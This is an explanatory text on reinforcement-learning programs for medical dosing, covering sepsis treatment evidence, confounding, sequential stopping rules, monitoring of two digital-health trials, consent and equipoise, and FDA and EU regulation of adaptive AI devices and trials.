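Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors give fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, to keep up blood pressure. Too little treatment can starve the organs of blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor can cut off circulation to the fingers or the gut. Letting a program experiment with these doses would put lives at risk, so researchers use large databases from intensive care units.

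The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Its reward was survival, with no separate limit on harm. The researchers estimated that its policy was better on average than the doctors' decisions. They also reported that deaths in a separate group of patients were lowest when the doctors' doses matched the system's.

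This pattern can appear even if the program's advice is useless. Suppose that 80% of patients are stable, get the usual dose and have a 10% risk of death. The other 20% are visibly getting worse, for reasons missing from the records. Doctors give them a higher dose, and 40% of them die. A program that cannot tell the groups apart might recommend the usual dose for everyone. The death rate would be 10% where doctor and program agree and 40% where they disagree. But if the higher dose had reduced the second group's risk from 50% to 40%, following the program would raise the overall death rate from 16% to 18%.

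This is unmeasured confounding, which Zhao identifies as the core problem of such studies. It can also arise outside sepsis, and could explain why patients in Wang and colleagues' study did worse when their insulin doses differed from the program's.

The large number of decisions further weakens the evidence. With a choice every four hours, three days of treatment involve 18 decisions, so very few records match the program's advice on all of them.

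In 2022, Paul Festor and colleagues, including some of the AI Clinician's developers, used old records to check the program's advice for four types of hazardous dosing. It recommended fewer hazardous doses than the doctors had given in three of these situations, with no clear difference in the fourth. The researchers then changed the reward to discourage such doses further. The study provides evidence about which doses the program would recommend, but it did not test what would happen to patients who received them.

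### From a good score to a tested treatment

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical learning program in steps. Researchers first check that the problem makes clinical sense, that past records can support the comparison, that the policy scores well, and that the score stays high when the assumptions change. They test the program in practice only after these checks, and then monitor it. Most work on intensive care is still at the early steps, and Zhao found too few prospective studies across health care to combine their results.

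A high score in one group of patients may also not hold in another. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a program called GLUCOSE, which learned insulin dosing from the records of 5,228 patients. On 920 further patients, its score was 1.29 points higher than the doctors'. On 649 patients in an external data set, the advantage was 0.39 points, a drop of 70%. Both figures are estimates from past cases, because GLUCOSE did not treat these patients.

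Even a perfect score on old records would leave some questions unanswered. Zhao notes that a record may show what a doctor ordered rather than what the patient received. A new policy also leads patients into conditions that were rare under the old one, so the program has less data on them. And doctors may ignore the program's advice, change it or follow it too readily.

A hospital can find some of these faults with a *silent trial*, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients but nobody acts on them. This can reveal missing data and obviously dangerous doses at no risk to the patients. But it can't measure the effect of following the recommendations. That requires a trial in which some patients receive the recommended treatment and others do not.

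### When constrained learning is feasible

The three fields differ in how quickly a mistake becomes visible and in what anyone can then do about it.

| | Meal insulin | Stimulation for tremor | Fluids and vasopressors in sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a useful result | Hours | Seconds to minutes | Hours for blood pressure, up to months for survival |
| Recovery from a bad choice | Usually possible if someone treats the low in time | Usually immediate when the current is lowered | Often impossible |
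| Measurement | Glucose sensor with some error | Motion sensor | Blood pressure and blood tests, which predict survival imperfectly |
| Safe default | Small bolus with normal background insulin | Previous setting | None, since many patients die even with standard care |

Quick results let a program correct itself before it repeats a mistake. A person who eats three meals a day provides about 90 results a month, while a patient with sepsis provides one survival result, after treatment has ended. A program that learns from survival can use that result to help later patients, but not to adjust the treatment of the patient it came from.

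Quick results don't help much if the sensor is wrong. If a glucose sensor reads 15 points too high, a program can keep every reading at 70 or above while true glucose falls to 55. More readings from the same sensor would not reveal the error, so the patient needs an occasional blood test or a wider safety margin. Stimulation for depression has a similar weakness because mood is hard to measure, even though the current is easy to turn down.

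The program's steps also have to be small enough that any harm they cause can be reversed. Mildly low blood sugar is a useful warning if the patient is awake and has sugar nearby, but during sleep it may go unnoticed until it becomes severe. A designer could therefore let the program try new doses at breakfast and lunch and use only well-tested doses in the evening.

The safe default matters most when something else fails. If the sensor disconnects, an insulin program can return to the normal background rate, and a stimulator can return to its previous setting. A sepsis program can hand the decision back to the doctors, but the patient remains in danger, and the designer cannot promise a low risk of death under any policy.

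Whether these conditions hold depends more on the decision than on the hospital department. Giving insulin after heart surgery is also intensive care, but staff can measure glucose within minutes and give sugar if it falls. Anesthesia is another promising case, because brain monitors respond quickly and a short-acting drug wears off soon after staff stop it. Zhao cites a study in which a reinforcement learning program controlled the anesthetic propofol in human volunteers. A designer who wants to introduce constrained learning in intensive care should start with decisions like these and leave vasopressor dosing in sepsis to doctors until controlled trials support a change.

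## Monitoring, stopping and oversight

Once a program starts treating people, its designer has to check whether the promised limit holds. Counting injuries can show that a strict limit has failed much sooner than it can confirm that the limit holds.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that none of the first n people suffers harm. If everybody's risk were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce it 5% of the time is about

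3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 people without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 1%. Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people without an injury, or about 4,700 if one of them is injured. Even a safe treatment can easily fail this test. With a true rate of 1 in 2,000, a group of 3,000 people would have no injuries only 22% of the time.

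A learning program changes its policy as it goes, so people face different risks. A clean record then supports only the claim that these risks add up to no more than about 3. For 300 people, it could mean that each had a risk of just under 1%, or that 30 people with weak kidneys had a risk of 9% each and the other 270 had none. The next person will be treated under a new policy, and the record gives no upper bound on that policy's risk.

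In the earlier example of 300 people, the promised limit on the risk of injury was 1 in 6,000 per person. Confirming that limit would take about 18,000 people without an injury, so the promise depends on assumptions far more than on trial data. But the trial can expose a false assumption. If the promise were true and injuries were independent, the chance of two or more injuries among 300 people would be about 1 in 800, so a second injury would be strong evidence against the promise.

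### False alarms from repeated looks

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if researchers look at the data once. Researchers should check for injuries before the end of a trial, but every extra look increases the probability of a false alarm. With equally spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. If the looks never end, a false alarm is certain. A false alarm may lead the program to drop a good treatment and leave people on a worse one.

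The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the US edition of a draft international guideline, similarly warns about trials that change their size after an early look at the results. An analysis that ignores the change can more than double the false-positive rate. Stopping early because a drug looks effective also tends to exaggerate its benefit, since trials are most likely to stop when the results happen to be extreme.

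One remedy is to schedule a few looks at the data in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. This works for a committee that meets three times, but not for a program that updates every night. *Anytime-valid* methods keep the false-alarm rate below its limit no matter how often anyone looks.

### A stopping rule for constant checking

The algorithm from Castellano and colleagues that drops an option after its first failure suits harms that should never happen. For harms that are acceptable at a low rate, they adapt Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose a clinic accepts a harm rate of 5% and wants to stop any treatment with a rate of 15% or more. It keeps a ratio that starts at 1 and changes after each patient:

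- If the patient suffers harm, multiply the ratio by 0.15/0.05 = 3.
- If not, multiply it by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.895.

The clinic stops the treatment when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of ever stopping a treatment that meets the 5% limit. With an α of 5%, the threshold is 20. Staff can apply the rule using a table of counts.

| Patients harmed | Stop if this happens within the first |
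|---|---|
| 3 | 5 patients |
| 4 | 16 patients |
| 5 | 27 patients |
| 6 | 38 patients |
| 8 | 60 patients |

Constant checking is allowed because the ratio behaves like a gambler's money. If the true harm rate is 5%, the bets are fair, because 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1. A gambler who starts with $1, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The argument still holds if the program changes its policy between patients, as long as each patient's risk is at most 5% at the time of treatment. The rule can therefore directly test a realized-cost constraint with a δ of 5%.

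Patients still have to be harmed before the rule can take effect. At a true harm rate of 15%, it stops after an average of 43 to 58 patients, six to nine of whom are harmed. At 30%, it stops after an average of 12 to 16 patients, with four or five harmed. At 8%, it may never stop, although the rate is above the limit. Raising α to 20% reduces the average at a 15% harm rate to between 23 and 39 patients, but makes the clinic more likely to abandon an acceptable treatment. This trade-off makes sense when the injury is serious and the existing treatment works fairly well. The protocol can require a pause after the first death, until somebody has found the cause.

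A single count of harms across all patients can miss a treatment that is dangerous for one group. If a group that makes up 10% of patients has a harm rate of 40% and everybody else has a rate of 2%, the overall rate is 5.8%, and the rule may never stop the treatment. Applied to the vulnerable group alone, the rule stops the treatment after an average of 8 to 11 patients. A clinic that monitors ten groups can use the union bound to divide α among them, which raises each threshold to 200 and the average to 14 to 17 patients.

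Slow side effects also weaken the rule. If harm takes 30 days to appear and two patients start treatment each day, about 60 more people will have started before the clinic knows the first patient's result. At a harm rate of 15%, about nine of them will be harmed, enough to stop the treatment under the rule. The clinic can limit this number only by enrolling people more slowly.

Kanrar and colleagues apply the anytime-valid approach to estimates instead of alarms. For each dose, they calculate intervals that should, with 95% probability, all contain its true benefit over placebo at every look. These intervals are more than one and a half times as wide as ordinary ones for the same data. The guarantee is approximate and begins only after enough people have taken part, so it doesn't cover the earliest participants.

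### Records to keep

After an injury, investigators need to know what the program knew at the time and why it chose the treatment. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, warn that some of this information is hard to reconstruct later, for instance if a programmer changed the code during the trial. A designer should keep at least the following:

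| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The assumptions behind each limit, and what would disprove them | Staff can see when a promise no longer applies |
| The probability of every available action, the random seeds and the code version | Auditors can repeat each decision and weight the results correctly |
| The recommended action, the action given and the reason for any override | The program must learn from the dose a patient received, not the one it proposed |
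| Near misses | They are more common than injuries, so they give an earlier warning |
| Missing and late results | People may stop reporting because they are ill |
| Results by subgroup | An average can hide a group at high risk |

When injuries are too rare to test a safety promise, near misses can be used instead. Suppose toxicity scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.67, and the limit is 10. Only about 1 person in 6,300 should exceed the limit, so a group of 300 will probably include nobody who does, but about 11 of them should score above 7. If 25 do, the model is almost certainly wrong, and the program should return to the baseline even though it has injured nobody. This check works only for harms with a measurable early stage, which a sudden allergic reaction may not have.

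Zhao also recommends tracking how often the program chooses each action. A sharp change may mean that the patients have changed, a sensor is faulty or an update has gone wrong. It should lead to a review, a return to an earlier version or a new trial.

### Monitoring two trials of health messages

*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports how monitoring worked in two trials with low-risk treatments. In Oralytics, a program decided twice a day whether to send a message encouraging tooth brushing to each of 79 people at risk of dental disease. Each person took part for 70 days, and the program updated its policy weekly. In MiWaves, a program sent messages to 122 people aged 18 to 25 to help them use less cannabis. Each person took part for 30 days, and the program updated its policy daily.

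The teams sorted possible faults into three levels. Red faults harm the participants' experience or the value of the data and need immediate attention. Yellow faults prevent the program from learning or from adapting its messages to the person. Green faults need only a written record so that statisticians can allow for them.

The Oralytics team also prepared fallbacks. Every morning, the program sent each phone a new message schedule for the next 70 days. The program crashed twice, and both times the phones used the last schedule they had received. Three other times, it lost contact with its database, for reasons the team had not found when it published the report. The program then gave each message a 50% chance of being on the schedule. It also stored any bad data without using it in the next update.

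The check for too many or too few messages never raised an alarm in either trial. Most of the faults came from the surrounding software. In MiWaves, the computer twice ran short of memory, which crashed the program and its database. The team added an automatic warning, which later went off once and gave them time to add memory. In Oralytics, staff noticed that only a few people had any messages scheduled. The learning program was working, but another program had not waited long enough for its output and had sent out blank schedules.

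The most worrying fault occurred on the first day of MiWaves. The team had removed some fraudulent participants without updating the program's list, so some people received the treatment chosen for somebody else. The team fixed this within a day and classed it as yellow. In an insulin trial, the same mix-up could kill someone. The severity of a fault depends on the treatment, so a designer can't copy the levels from one trial to another.

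A fallback has to suit the treatment. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that failures can spread quickly and silently without monitoring, and uses the random choice in Oralytics as an example of a fallback. A random message about brushing is harmless, but a random insulin dose could harm the patient, so a drug program has to fall back on standard care or on the person's last well-tested dose.

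These trials are good evidence that a small team can keep a learning program running and catch its software faults, but not that it can prevent injuries, because the messages could hardly cause any. Everyone in both trials had the program, so neither trial could compare it with ordinary care. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, announced a randomized second phase of Oralytics for spring 2025.

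### Monitoring boards and clinicians

Many drug trials have a *data and safety monitoring board*, a group of independent experts who see the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. Board members can notice things that no formula covers, such as an unexpected kind of side effect. The FDA's E20 draft describes a trial that plans to continue with the more effective of two doses. If the doses prove equally effective but the higher one raises a new safety concern, the board needs to be free to depart from the plan. The draft therefore recommends analysis methods that remain valid if the board does so. It also advises sponsors to go through the planned changes with the board before the trial starts.

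If a program updates nightly and its board meets every three months, about 90 updates happen between meetings. The board can approve the rules for learning and stopping, but software has to apply them between meetings. The board should also decide in advance which alarms will pause treatment without its approval.

A clinician who reviews each dose can act faster, but the share of errors they catch can change. Suppose a program proposes a dangerous dose once in 200 decisions, and doctors catch 80% of these. One decision in 1,000 then results in a dangerous dose. If months of good advice make the doctors less attentive and they catch only 40%, the rate rises to three in 1,000, although the program has not changed. Trusting a machine too readily is called *automation bias*. Frequent unnecessary warnings cause the opposite problem, *alert fatigue*, in which staff dismiss warnings without reading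 them.

Zhao therefore treats the program and its clinicians as a joint policy and recommends recording how the advice appeared on the screen, how long clinicians took to respond and what they changed. The program's explanation can be convincing without its reasons being correct. Hospitals can measure how closely clinicians check the advice by including dangerous recommendations in training cases, where no patient is at risk. The software still needs fixed dose limits, since these don't depend on anyone's attention.

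### Who may bear the risk

The ethical dispute is whether a program may give somebody a treatment partly to benefit later patients. Opponents argue that sick people come for treatment and that nobody may use them as a means to help strangers. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki says that the search for knowledge must never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. Defenders of exploration answer that every effective drug exists because earlier people took a risk, and that refusing to explore harms later patients, who are just as real. Statisticians at the MRC Biostatistics Unit, commenting on E20, say that trials exist to benefit both current and later patients and must put patient welfare first, but this doesn't settle what to do when the two groups' interests conflict.

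The usual compromise is *equipoise*, or uncertainty about which treatment is better. If the person choosing the treatment must be uncertain, a learning program violates equipoise almost immediately, because it favors one treatment after the first few results. In 1987, the philosopher Benjamin Freedman proposed that the uncertainty should instead exist among experts as a group. A program that estimates a 70% chance that drug A is better could then still assign drug B, since many experts would not be convinced by those odds.

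Freedman's version seems better for a learning program, but it needs a clear stopping rule. Otherwise, the program could keep assigning drug B long after most doctors would have refused it. In the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues kept the probability of sending a message away from 0 and 1 throughout so that they could later compare the message's effects. Under the same rule, a drug trial would keep giving some people the treatment that looked worse. An anytime-valid test can determine when to stop, if the researchers agree on the threshold before they enroll anyone.

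Consent is also necessary, but it cannot justify every risk. People can only agree to what they understand, so they need to know that some choices serve partly to gather information and that the earliest participants face the most uncertainty. Researchers should state the safety guarantee as a number of people, such as "about three in 300 may be harmed", rather than as a value of δ. Nobody can describe in advance the policy the program will have learned after a month, so participants have to consent to a range of treatments and a maximum risk. Researchers have to ask again before the program goes outside that range. An unconscious patient with sepsis cannot consent, which is another reason not to start with sepsis.

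Caution can also injure people. Suppose 20% of patients have a serious complication on the old treatment and 15% on the new one. A stopping rule that keeps 100 more people on the old treatment than necessary causes about five extra serious complications. Monitors can easily overlook these complications because they look for harm from the new treatment and regard complications on the old one as part of the disease. A fair monitoring plan therefore counts serious events in both groups and includes a rule for stopping when the new treatment is clearly better.

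Accepted practice lets people take some risk for the benefit of others. Healthy volunteers in first-in-human trials get no medical benefit, but ethics committees approve these trials if the risk is low and the consent is sound. The practical questions are how much risk one person may take and whether that person has really agreed to it. The limit on individual risk should not rise with the total benefit to later patients, because a program with enough future patients could then justify almost any injury.

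### What regulators allow

US rules let the maker of an AI device plan its changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024), a law firm's summary of the earlier version, explains that the FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application. The maker can then make the authorized changes without a new application. The plan must describe the changes, the risks, and the tests that each new version must pass. For example, a maker could plan to retrain a glucose forecasting model twice a year and release each new version only if its errors stay below a stated level.

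An authorized device may therefore keep learning in use, but only within limits that the FDA has reviewed. Some devices already adapt to their individual users. The iLet, an insulin system that the FDA cleared in 2023, continually adjusts its doses to its user's glucose readings by fixed rules. No authorized device appears to experiment on its users and revise its policy for all of them without its maker's involvement. A plan might cover such automatic updates in principle, but the maker would have to specify in advance what could change and how the software would check each change.

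For drug trials, the FDA's E20 draft allows changes based on early results if the researchers specify them before the trial starts. The draft mainly covers confirmatory trials, which test whether a drug works well enough to approve. Changes in these trials should be few and simple, and sponsors should justify them against alternatives. These limits leave little room for a bandit that adjusts its choices after every patient. It fits better in an early trial, where the guideline's principles still apply. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies and industry groups objected to the draft because it seems to require more justification for adaptive trials than for ordinary ones.

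The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes guidelines for drug regulators around the world, endorsed the E20 draft in June 2025. The FDA published it that September with the label "Not for implementation". Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, lists only one newly final guideline in its account of the June 2026 assembly, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, and it is not E20. The next assembly was due in November 2026.

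Many dose-finding programs, including EWOC, use Bayesian statistics, which combine trial results with assumptions made beforehand. The FDA has had guidance on Bayesian trials of devices since 2010 and published draft guidance for drugs in January 2026. Sponsors have to justify their starting assumptions, which matters most in small trials, where those assumptions can outweigh the data. E20 applies the same principles to Bayesian trials as to others. On its page about the E20 draft, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, the European Medicines Agency asks for more examples of suitable uses of Bayesian methods.

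The agency is stricter about models that learn during a trial, and its 2024 paper on AI in drug development rules this out for pivotal trials, the ones that support approval. The EU's AI Act is closer to the US approach to devices. Changes that the maker of a high-risk system sets out in advance, at the first assessment, do not count as a substantial modification and so do not require a new assessment. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices, which remain subject to the EU's separate device rules.
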